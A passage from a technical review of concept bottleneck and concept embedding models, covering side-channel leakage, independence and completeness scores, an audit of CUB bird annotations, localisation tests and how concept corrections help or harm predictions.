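which gives q = 1/β when β is between 1 and 2. If β is below 1, the penalty is too weak to matter and q stays at 1. At β = 1.25, q is 0.8. The head is less confident but still picks the correct twin, so neither accuracy nor SIS has changed. At β = 2, q reaches 1/2 and the channel has no effect. Accuracy on the twins drops to 50%, and SIS rises to 100%. Real images differ in how much they need the channel, so the change would probably be more gradual.

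On MNIST-Addition, the penalty let models with neural-network heads reach high accuracy without depending on the channel, but models with simpler heads could still do only one or the other. On CelebA, the penalty raised the SIS of a model with extra unlabelled units by more than channel dropout or separate totals did. It also made models respond better to corrected concepts.

The penalty may lower accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, the most accurate linear residual model, which passes concepts and unlabelled units to a linear head, reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. However, picking the most accurate of several penalised models tends to select one with a weak penalty, so the 0.19-point difference probably underestimates the accuracy lost under strong independence.

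Without the selected penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled units, but adding it gave the largest weights to concepts such as "gray hair". Weights alone are imperfect evidence, because a unit with a small weight can still have a large effect if its values are large.

The comparison of SIS with and without the penalty is also slightly uneven, because penalised models learned their replacement value of z during training, while the others used an average that their heads may never have received as input. Some of the improvement in SIS could come from this difference.

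### The completeness score

Before SIS, Havasi and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the relevant information the concepts contain. Their completeness score is

C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x),

the information the concepts give about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the image give together. In the eight-species example, C is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing once the concepts are known.

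To estimate C, they train a side-channel model and then a small network that guesses the channel's value from the concepts. The estimate is

C ≈ [H(y) + average log p(y | c, guessed z)] / [H(y) + average log p(y | c, z from the image)],

where the probability inside each logarithm is an average over possible values of z. The small network also gives users a way to run the model without information from the channel.

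Havasi and colleagues tested the score, C, on CUB and on a hospital task that uses 22 concepts to predict an early-warning score from patients' vital signs. On both, C approached 1 as they added concept groups. On CUB, it reached 1 while accuracy from the true concepts was still rising. They explain that some concepts, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help to identify a species but add information that the photograph does not contain.

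When they replaced the channel with guesses, accuracy matched that of a hard CBM with no channel. They concluded that the channel had captured only the information missing from the concepts. The matching accuracy is consistent with this conclusion but does not show that the head used the concepts for everything else.

The copy model shows why, because its head ignores the concepts but the small network can still guess its species code from them. The guess is always right for the four species with unique concept profiles and right half the time for twins. The numerator is therefore 3 − 1/2 = 2.5 bits, and C is 0.83, the same as for the twin model. Debot and Marra make the same objection. Completeness measures how much the channel adds to the concepts, while SIS measures how often the prediction depends on the channel.

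Both measures assume that the concepts have their intended meaning. Debot and Marra assume that supervised concepts are understandable and that leakage has already been addressed. A plain CBM has no side channel to replace, so its SIS is 100% regardless of what its concept scores respond to.

### What the bird annotations can support

Saralajew and colleagues examined the scores in their 2026 audit of CUB, starting with the labels. They compared the annotator's judgement of each of the 112 attributes in each photograph with the class-level label. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, which leaves roughly 20 disagreements per photograph. Keeping only the judgements that annotators marked as definite removed about 45% of the pairs but raised agreement only to 84%.

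In about 65% of the disagreements, the annotator had marked an attribute as present but the species label listed it as absent. In the rest, the species label listed an attribute that the annotator had not marked.

A concept predictor that matched the annotator on every photograph would score 82% against the class-level labels. The CBM and CEM in the audit both scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting attributes typical of the species, including some the photograph does not show.

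This argument is strongest for hidden attributes. It is weaker for visible ones, because some of the disagreements must be annotators' mistakes, and a careful observer would agree with the class-level labels more often than a crowdworker did. In the audit, CEMs trained on instance-level labels agreed with the class-level labels 84% of the time and with new instance-level labels 80% of the time. This is some evidence of annotators' mistakes, but learning to recognise the species could also produce this pattern.

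Results from Havasi and colleagues support the same interpretation. Their autoregressive CBM predicted all 112 class-level attributes correctly on 81.4% of photographs and the species correctly on 81.7%. Such similar rates would be expected if the model recognised the species and then filled in its standard attributes, but they do not prove that it works this way.

The earlier figure of about 37% for predicting species from the annotators' labels comes from this audit. The best of three kinds of classifier trained without the photographs was a small neural network, which reached 37.5%. Image models can legitimately exceed this because they may identify a wing's features more accurately than the annotator did, and may detect shades of brown that a yes-or-no label cannot express. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a rough reference band, not a ceiling. An accuracy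 above 70% still needs an explanation of where the extra information comes from.

### Predicting species from the displayed scores

One possible source is information that reaches the label without appearing in the displayed scores. Saralajew and colleagues tested for this with probes, simple classifiers trained on the outputs of a finished model. They froze a CEM or a jointly trained CBM, recorded its concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them. The bypass gap is

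(model's own accuracy) − (probe's accuracy from displayed scores).

A large gap suggests that the model uses information the user cannot see. Further probes were trained on scores thresholded to 0 or 1 and on the CEM's internal vectors. Both models used a ResNet-18 backbone. The table gives mean accuracy over three seeds, in per cent.

| Model and labels | Concept accuracy | Own task accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on thresholded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap |
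|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 94.9 | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 |
| CBM, class-level | 94.8 | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 |
| CEM, instance-level | 79.8 | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 |
| CBM, instance-level | 80.2 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 |

With instance-level labels, a probe on the CEM's displayed scores is 15.3 points less accurate than the model itself. A probe on its vectors recovers all 15.3 points, so the vectors contain the species information that the scores lack. This also shows that a probe can match the model's own head when the information is available.

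The 7.2-point gap with class-level labels is harder to interpret, because the plain CBM has a gap of 3.6 points even though its head receives only concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the two gaps directly. The CBM's head was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained on frozen scores, and this difference may account for some of the gap. The plain CBM's gap therefore seems to reflect how far the probe can fall short, and a similar shortfall could account for up to half of the CEM's gap. A linear probe might also miss information that the scores carry in a nonlinear form.

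Another test of the class-level CEM gave a similar result. For each photograph, the researchers thresholded the displayed concepts and found the species with the closest concept profile. That species matched the CEM's own prediction for only 79.5% of photographs.

Most of the CEM's species information is in its displayed scores. With class-level labels, the species can be predicted from these scores with nearly 70% accuracy, almost twice the 37.5% reference, and thresholding the scores barely lowers that accuracy. Hard scores do not solve this problem, because a predicted concept profile can identify the species regardless of how the model produced it.

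The instance-level CBM's scores are poor predictors of whether their concepts are present, with an AUC of 64.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a linear classifier using these scores picks the correct species from 200 options 57.2% of the time.

### Limiting what each score can see

Saralajew and colleagues next asked where the species information in the scores came from. They suspected that scores based on most of the photograph could pick up cues from anywhere on the bird or in the background. To test this, they replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square of the image. A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

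Every model gave each concept its own layers. These turned each location (u,v) into a vector z_i(u,v), and the concept's score was its best match anywhere in the image with a learned vector p_i:

s_i = max over (u,v) of cos(z_i(u,v), p_i).

The researchers trained most of the models on class-level concept labels alone. They then froze the models' concept scores and trained a linear probe on them to predict the species, so no model could bypass them. The table gives the results as percentages.

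| Backbone | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole image | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Joint | 70.6 | 55.0 |

Moving from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by about 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. This suggests that much of the species information came from outside the patch needed to score a concept. Some of that information was probably legitimate, since a small patch cannot show a bird's size or overall shape. The two backbones also differ in more than patch size, so Saralajew and colleagues present the sweep as evidence of where species information enters, without claiming an exact breakdown.

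They also describe the 33-pixel model as carrying about as much species information as the concept annotations do, though the agreement is rough. The model's 42.8% with class-level training is close to the 37.5% reference, but the reference comes from instance-level labels. When trained on those labels, the same model reached 25.2%, about 12 points below the reference.

The joint-training result is easier to interpret because the backbone is the same. Adding the task loss raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, increasing the number of wrong attributes per photograph from about 11 to 33. The task loss made the scores more useful for recognising species but less accurate as descriptions of the bird, even though each score still depended on a single small patch.

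The effects of two other design choices were less clear. Sharing layers between concepts reduced both concept accuracy and species accuracy, so separate layers do not seem to reduce accuracy in this design. The researchers also suspected that ordinary scores carry species information through the length of the image's feature vector, since a longer vector raises or lowers many scores at once. In a separate CBM, fixing the length of both the feature and concept vectors cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell by only about a point. But species accuracy was still 72.1% with cosine scores on the ResNet-50 backbone, so vector length cannot be essential. The fixed-length CBM may have trained badly because its scores were confined between −1 and 1.

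### Whether a score follows the named part

Earlier researchers studied this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that a wing concept responded to the whole bird and that a leg-colour concept did not respond to the leg. They also doubted that existing saliency methods suited concept models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) showed that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps, and that a model could predict a bill's length without seeing the bill. Someone who saw one convincing map might not realise that the same pixels supported several unrelated concepts.

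Labels seem to be part of the cause. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compared models trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays. With instance-level labels, the maps differed between concepts, although some still fell outside the regions that annotators had outlined. With class-level labels, all the concepts had very similar maps. If two concepts always appear together in training, the network can predict both without learning which part of the image belongs to which.

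*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and recommended large datasets with varied combinations of concepts. It also recommended models with more capacity to represent concepts, such as CEMs. That advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's own bird results, which Saralajew and colleagues summarise. Masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed the concept accuracy of CEMs and probabilistic CBMs by at most 3.5 points.

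Part annotations allow a more direct test. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) locates the image region that each concept score depends on and checks whether it contains the annotated part. The trustworthiness score is the share of images that pass, averaged over concepts. For models that do not locate concepts themselves, the region comes from a saliency method, which adds some uncertainty to the result. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts in standard CBMs failed this test with all eight backbones.

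The 33-pixel BagNet needs no saliency method, because each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of its patch lay within about 34 pixels of the named part. They included only attributes that were present and predicted as present, and whose part was visible. The table gives the share located correctly.

| Part of the bird | Class-level training | Instance-level training |
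|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the bird's head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, and heads are distinctive, so recognising the head is enough to predict them all. Instance-level labels weakened this shortcut but did not remove it. A stricter test measured how often the patch for an attribute of one part, such as its colour, was closer to that part than to another part with the same attribute. It was closer 56.9% of the time with instance-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, compared with 50% by chance.

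For models without local patches, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part, measured how far the concept score fell, and compared that drop with the effect of blurring a random area. Both models in this test had class-level training.

| Model | Range of scores | Fall when the named part is blurred | Extra fall compared with a random area | Predictions that change, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
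| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.355 | 29.1 |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 19.4 |

The CEM's displayed scores barely changed when the part they describe was removed, but its species prediction changed in nearly a fifth of cases. A user watching the scores would see no reason for the change. The size of the effect is uncertain because a probability close to 1 can change little even when the model loses real confidence. For example, a fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. The two rows also use different scales, backbones and image crops, so 0.437 and 0.034 are not directly comparable.

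Blurring the head lowered the BagNet's scores for head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their own concepts by only 0.135. The BagNet's larger response therefore does not mean that it used the right parts.

A misplaced score could also make corrections unreliable. If the "curved beak" score actually responds to signs of a particular species, the label head learns to use it as evidence for that species. A birder who changes the score after looking at the beak gives the head a number that means something different from what it meant in training. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so the harm on CUB remains unmeasured.

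### What each test misses

The tests can give opposite results for the same model. The table shows their results for the twin and copy models and for two CBMs that classify the same eight species. The "soft CBM" separates twins by giving them slightly different scores for the same concept, as in the earlier example with 0.91 and 0.97. The "head-reading CBM" gives correct hard scores but bases them all on the bird's head. The threshold loss is how much the probe's accuracy drops when it receives hard scores.

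| Model | Task accuracy | SIS | Bypass gap | Threshold loss | Do scores depend on the named part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin model | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 0 | Yes |
| Copy model | 100% | 12.5% | 25 points | 0 | Yes |
| Soft CBM | 100% | 100% | 0 | 25 points | Yes |
| Head-reading CBM | 75% | 100% | 0 | 0 | No |

The twin and copy models have the same bypass gap because a probe measures what can be predicted from the scores, not what the head uses. If the concepts were complete, the copy model's gap would be zero even though its head still did not use them. The 7.2-point gap the audit found for the CEM therefore does not bound how much its predictions depend on the vectors. Replacing the vectors with fixed ones would test that dependence. Debot and Marra ran this test for CEMs on faces and digits, but neither they nor Saralajew and colleagues applied both SIS and probes to the same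 model.

SIS gives both CBMs a perfect score, although the soft one passes on information beyond what its concepts mean and the other uses the bird's head to predict concepts about other parts. Only localisation or occlusion tests would detect the second fault, and they require concepts with a definite place in the image. For this reason, Saralajew and colleagues had to leave size, overall shape and primary colour out of their localisation test. Many of the hospital and telescope measurements used in other concept models have no location to cover.

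## Whether recovering accuracy this way gives up legibility

Concept embeddings and side channels make the displayed concepts a less complete account of why the model gave a label. With suitable training, the model can still give better labels when a person corrects its concepts. But when new images differ from the training images, the extra information carried by the embeddings or side channels can stop these corrections from helping.

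### Two kinds of interpretability

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability, one for the label head's inputs and one for the head itself. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on quantities people can interpret, which in their framework means the supervised concepts. It has functional interpretability if people can follow how the head calculates a label from its inputs. Linear layers, logic rules and small decision trees usually qualify, while neural networks do not.

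Their example is a linear head with one unlabelled neuron. Suppose the neuron already holds the answer, 1 for a crow and 0 for a raven, and the head gives it a large weight and every concept a weight of zero. Anyone can see from the weights how the head reached its answer, but they learn only that it copied the neuron. This model has functional interpretability without representation interpretability. If the neuron instead has a constant value and a deep network computes the label from the concepts, all the information comes from named concepts, but nobody can easily follow how they combine.

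A linear head is therefore weak evidence of legibility if some of its inputs are unlabelled. The two kinds of interpretability can also conflict. On digit addition, choosing a readable head made the model depend more on unreadable inputs. A channel in a readable form, such as a logic rule, is still unlabelled, because Debot and Marra point out that it would be a concept if people agreed on its meaning.

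By the standard of representation interpretability, the loss is real, as the low Sidechannel Independence Scores (SIS) of models trained only for accuracy show.

### Correcting concepts in hybrid models

Hybrid CBMs can also respond poorly to corrections, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in their 2022 tests of CEMs. Accurate concept scores do not prevent this. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* compared eight concept models on the full CUB set. The hybrid CBM had the highest mean concept AUC, 94.5% against 89.6% for the CEM, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues still considered it a poor choice where people correct the model.

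Later experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga suggest that the problem depends on the size of the channel and on the concept set. With 22 bird concepts, corrections helped a hybrid CBM with a small channel about as much as they helped an independent CBM, or more. When the channel had 500 extra units, corrections did not improve accuracy. With all 112 concepts, they did improve the large hybrid's accuracy, though less than the independent CBM's. A likely reason corrections failed is that ordinary joint training does little to make the head use a concept if the channel carries the same information more reliably.

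### When the images change

Once someone has corrected every concept in a strict CBM, the label head receives the same numbers whether the photograph is clear or noisy. In a CEM, a correction only chooses between two vectors that the network has computed from the photograph, so noise can affect both. In the earlier example, the active vector for "black wing" was (2, 1), and the head subtracted the second number from the first. If noise changes the vector to (1, 3), the result falls from 1 to −2, which reverses the evidence, and confirming that the wing is black does not change it back.

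*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* takes its name from this effect. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on clean images and tested them on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. They then corrected randomly chosen concepts and compared each model with a classifier given only the corrected values. A model should do at least as well as this classifier, since the model has both the corrected values and the image.

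On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, adding noise to 5% of the pixels cut the CEM's accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1% before any concepts were corrected. The same noise cut the accuracy of MixCEM, which shrinks the image-dependent part of each vector when the concept prediction is uncertain, from 74.5% to 29.7%. Correcting every concept made a plain CBM as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but the CEM remained significantly less accurate on noisy images.

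MixCEM is trained for this situation. One loss term trains the head to predict the label from the fixed vectors and the true concepts alone, and training also drops the image-dependent parts at random. Among the models that stay accurate with missing concepts, only MixCEM usually matched the concepts-only classifier on noisy images, though it fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA. Its largest advantage was on AwA2 with a tenth of the concepts, where corrections made it up to about 48% more accurate than the CEM and 41% more accurate than IntCEM. It showed similar benefits with blurring, lower resolution, geometric distortion and a switch from MNIST digits to colour images of real-world digits.

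Another test used TravelingBirds, a dataset of the birds pasted onto new backgrounds. With incomplete concepts and backgrounds that no longer matched the species, MixCEM was more than 10 points ahead of IntCEM once every concept was correct. With complete concepts and no corrections, a probabilistic CBM did better than MixCEM. Both MixCEM and the probabilistic CBM include vectors that are the same for every image, which may keep background cues from reaching the head.

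MixCEM reduces leakage poisoning but does not eliminate it. When concepts are missing, it does not always regain its clean-image accuracy, even after corrections. If the noise makes a concept unreadable to the expert too, the expert cannot correct it.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every useful concept in advance, so a strict bottleneck must lose accuracy. He also cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability. He takes the remaining accuracy gaps of annotation-free CBMs as a sign that their concept lists are incomplete, but that inference is less secure, because distillation closed part of one such gap without changing the concept scores.

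He adds that a strict CBM with missing concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. This seems to conflate explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why the model gave its answer. If two species share all their listed concepts, a strict CBM cannot explain why the bird belongs to one of them. But a person can explain the model's answer, because the displayed scores determine it, and can see that the two species are tied. A model with a side channel picks the correct species, and the displayed concepts give no reason for the choice. The strict model is less accurate, but its behaviour is easier to explain.

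He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts. Each concept's representation has a part that a correction replaces, C̄_i, and a remainder, R_i. R is all the remainders together, which in a hybrid CBM is the side channel.

- **Sufficiency** requires I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainder must hold all the information about the label that the image contains and the concepts lack.
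- **Localisation** requires I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i), where "−i" means every concept except i. The replaceable part must contribute as much information about the label as the true concept would, so the remainder should not already contain it.

In the eight-species example, the concepts lack half a bit of the information needed to identify the species. A channel that distinguishes the two species in each twin pair, and outputs a random bit for the other four species, meets both the sufficiency and localisation conditions exactly. A channel that encodes the whole species is also sufficient, but it fails localisation. Once the head has this second channel, the concept scores add nothing, even though the true concepts carry information about the species.

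### Training with every concept corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage with L_int, the task loss when every concept has its true value. If the head can represent the best possible prediction and corrections affect only the concept parts, the lowest value this loss can reach for a given representation is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it and has to increase I(Y;R|C), the quantity that sufficiency requires. In the eight-species example, the loss starts at half a bit and reaches zero when the channel separates the twins.

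The loss does not enforce localisation directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the units that hold its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. But the ordinary task loss may encourage a second copy in the channel, because that copy still helps the head when predicted concepts are unreliable.

His experiments mostly use CUB with 22 concepts. L_int made both the large hybrid CBM and CEMs trained without RandInt highly responsive to corrections. This hybrid beat the independent CBM by 25.7 points in the earlier comparison, although their mean concept AUCs were almost equal, at 93.7% and 93.9%. With enough concepts corrected, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 corrected, so its side channel was still contributing.

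He repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, AwA2 with nine concepts, the original 312 CUB attributes and SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images per class. Models that keep their extra information after a correction again became highly responsive. On SUN, he also switched off 75% of the side-channel units at random during training to keep the channel from memorising images. Scalar CBMs did less well on AwA2, where their accuracy started above the independent CBM's but fell with the first corrections. This is presumably because a correction overwrites the number that also carries the leaked information.

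He compared the weights in the hybrid's head with those in a strict model's to test whether both use concepts in the same way. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The hybrid has 522 inputs (22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units), yet its list shared an average of 4.31 entries with the independent CBM's. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared an average of 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

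These weights are good evidence that the head ranks concepts in a familiar order, but weaker evidence that concepts decide the label. Five concepts, each with a weight of 2 and a value of 1, would add 10 to a species' total, while 500 unlabelled units, each with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, would add 50 without appearing among the top five weights.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leaky models are no less interpretable by the usual measures, and that broader complaints are unfalsifiable without a definition of interpretability. Debot and Marra's score provides a definition that a model can fail to meet, but Espinosa Zarlenga did not apply it to the hybrid.

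He also sets aside the concern that models rely on misleading cues, since it applies to neural networks in general. That is reasonable for cues such as backgrounds, but leakage poisoning seems more specific to these designs, because a strict CBM recovered once its concepts were correct.

### How a true concept can make a prediction worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. This intervention harm, measured as the increase in average task loss when true concept values replace predicted ones, can be arbitrarily large.

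In their construction, the label is Y = C + bU, where C is the model's only named concept and U is a feature missing from the concept list. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose b = 10 and the predicted concept Ĉ is wrong 1% of the time. The side channel Z is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal and 1 if they differ. The head computes U by comparing Ĉ with Z, then outputs Ĉ + 10U.

Before any correction, the head always recovers U, so a wrongly predicted concept shifts the prediction by only 1. The table shows an example with C = 1, U = 0 and a true label of 1, where the model wrongly predicts the concept as 0.

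| | Concept input | Channel Z | U inferred by the head | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The head could recover U from the channel only in combination with the wrong concept. Correcting the concept without changing the channel makes the head compute the wrong value of U, which affects the output ten times as much as the concept does. Since 1% of concepts are wrong, correcting them raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1.

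Localisation holds exactly, because given Z, the predicted concept gives one bit of information about the label, the same as the true concept. Sufficiency falls short by about 0.08 bits out of 1. With an error rate of 0.1% and b = 1,000, the shortfall drops to about 0.01 bits, but the error after correction rises to 1,000.

Whether the added error can be called arbitrarily large depends partly on the units. The label's variance, (1 + b²)/4, also grows with b, and the added error is always less than four times the concept error rate when measured as a share of that variance. In the first example, it is about 4% of the variance. The theorem also uses a head suited to uncorrected inputs. Training with L_int would favour a channel that carries U directly, since corrections would then cause no error. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that a model's response to corrections depends on its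 head as well as its representation, and the theorem gives a concrete case in which a sensible head fails.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

L_int covers only the case where someone corrects every concept. A birder is more likely to correct two or three out of a hundred. Suppose the model mistakes a species with black wings and a black tail for one with brown wings and a brown tail. If the birder corrects only the wings, the head receives a combination that matches neither species, and the prediction may get worse until the birder corrects the tail too. This can happen even if the concept set is complete.

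Verghese and colleagues call an increase in loss after correcting some concepts partial harm, and an increase after correcting all of them endpoint harm. To reduce partial harm, they add a monotonic loss. Training picks a random set S of already corrected concepts and one further concept i, and applies the penalty

max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S),

where ℓ is the task loss for an example. The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or makes no difference. It can change the side channel and the label head but not the concept predictor, so the model cannot reduce it by altering the displayed concepts.

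They first tested hybrid models on synthetic data with five named concepts and 2 to 15 missing ones, checking all 120 orders in which someone could correct the five. Without either loss, 84% of the orders caused harm at some point. L_int made correcting all five beneficial on average, but correcting only some of them could still cause harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. It reduced harm after full correction less effectively than L_int, so the two losses complement each other.

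The CUB experiments used hybrid models with 32 unlabelled units, trained on frozen CLIP features with instance-level labels for 80 different sets of 50 attributes. The concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. Without L_int or the monotonic loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average log loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them reduced the log loss by 0.0019. The table shows the further effect of adding the monotonic loss.

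| Measure | L_int only | L_int and monotonic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm (log loss) | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Correction orders with any partial harm, % | 91.2 | 51.4 |
| Species accuracy before corrections, % | 78.21 | 78.11 |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by 92.6% and had almost no effect on accuracy. But that harm was already small, since a rise of 0.0054 in log loss lowers the probability of the correct species by about 0.5% in a typical case. The researchers counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate step, so the 91.2% figure measures how common harm is but not how serious it is. The losses are also averages over the test photographs, and corrections may affect the predictions for individual birds much more.

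L_int also made the displayed concepts less accurate, raising their mean squared error above the 0.1410 measured without either loss. The monotonic loss undid only part of this increase. Training a model to respond better to corrections can therefore make its concepts slightly less reliable for someone who reads them without correcting them.

### What intervention tests can establish

A model may respond perfectly to concept corrections and still rely on the side channel for its labels when nobody corrects it. Suppose two species differ only in whether they have a crest. The head adds 10 × (crest score − 0.5) to a channel value of +3 or −3, and predicts the crested species if the total is positive. If predicted crest scores always lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the concept contributes between −2 and +2, so the channel decides every label. When someone sets the score to 0 or 1, the concept contributes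 −5 or +5 and decides the label.

If the channel is right for 90% of birds, correcting the crest raises accuracy from 90% to 100%, and an intervention test would show an ideal response. But if the predicted crest is right only 60% of the time and its errors are independent of the channel's, switching off the channel leaves 58% of the original predictions unchanged. Debot and Marra make the more general point that how well a model responds to corrections depends on its architecture and on whether the corrected inputs resemble its training inputs, as well as on how much it uses the concepts.

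Espinosa Zarlenga's large hybrid may be a real example. It responds strongly to corrections, but if switching off its channel lowered its accuracy to the independent CBM's, at least 25.7% of its predictions would have to change, so its SIS could not exceed about 74%.

He also trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, replacing the values of 22 chosen neurons with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, although its mean concept AUC was only 80.8%. A person could improve its answers by supplying true concept values, but would learn less from reading the concept scores it predicts.

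The source of the corrections matters too. On CUB, researchers often correct concepts with class-level labels. Twenty-two of these labels are enough to identify the species of most birds, so correcting every concept gives the model much of the answer. Verghese and colleagues used instance-level labels, and full correction barely changed their models' average loss. Their models, features and concept sets also differed, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

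A model that responds poorly to corrections may still use its concepts. The soft joint CBM that lost accuracy during corrections in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* had no side channel, so all its predictions passed through its concept scores.
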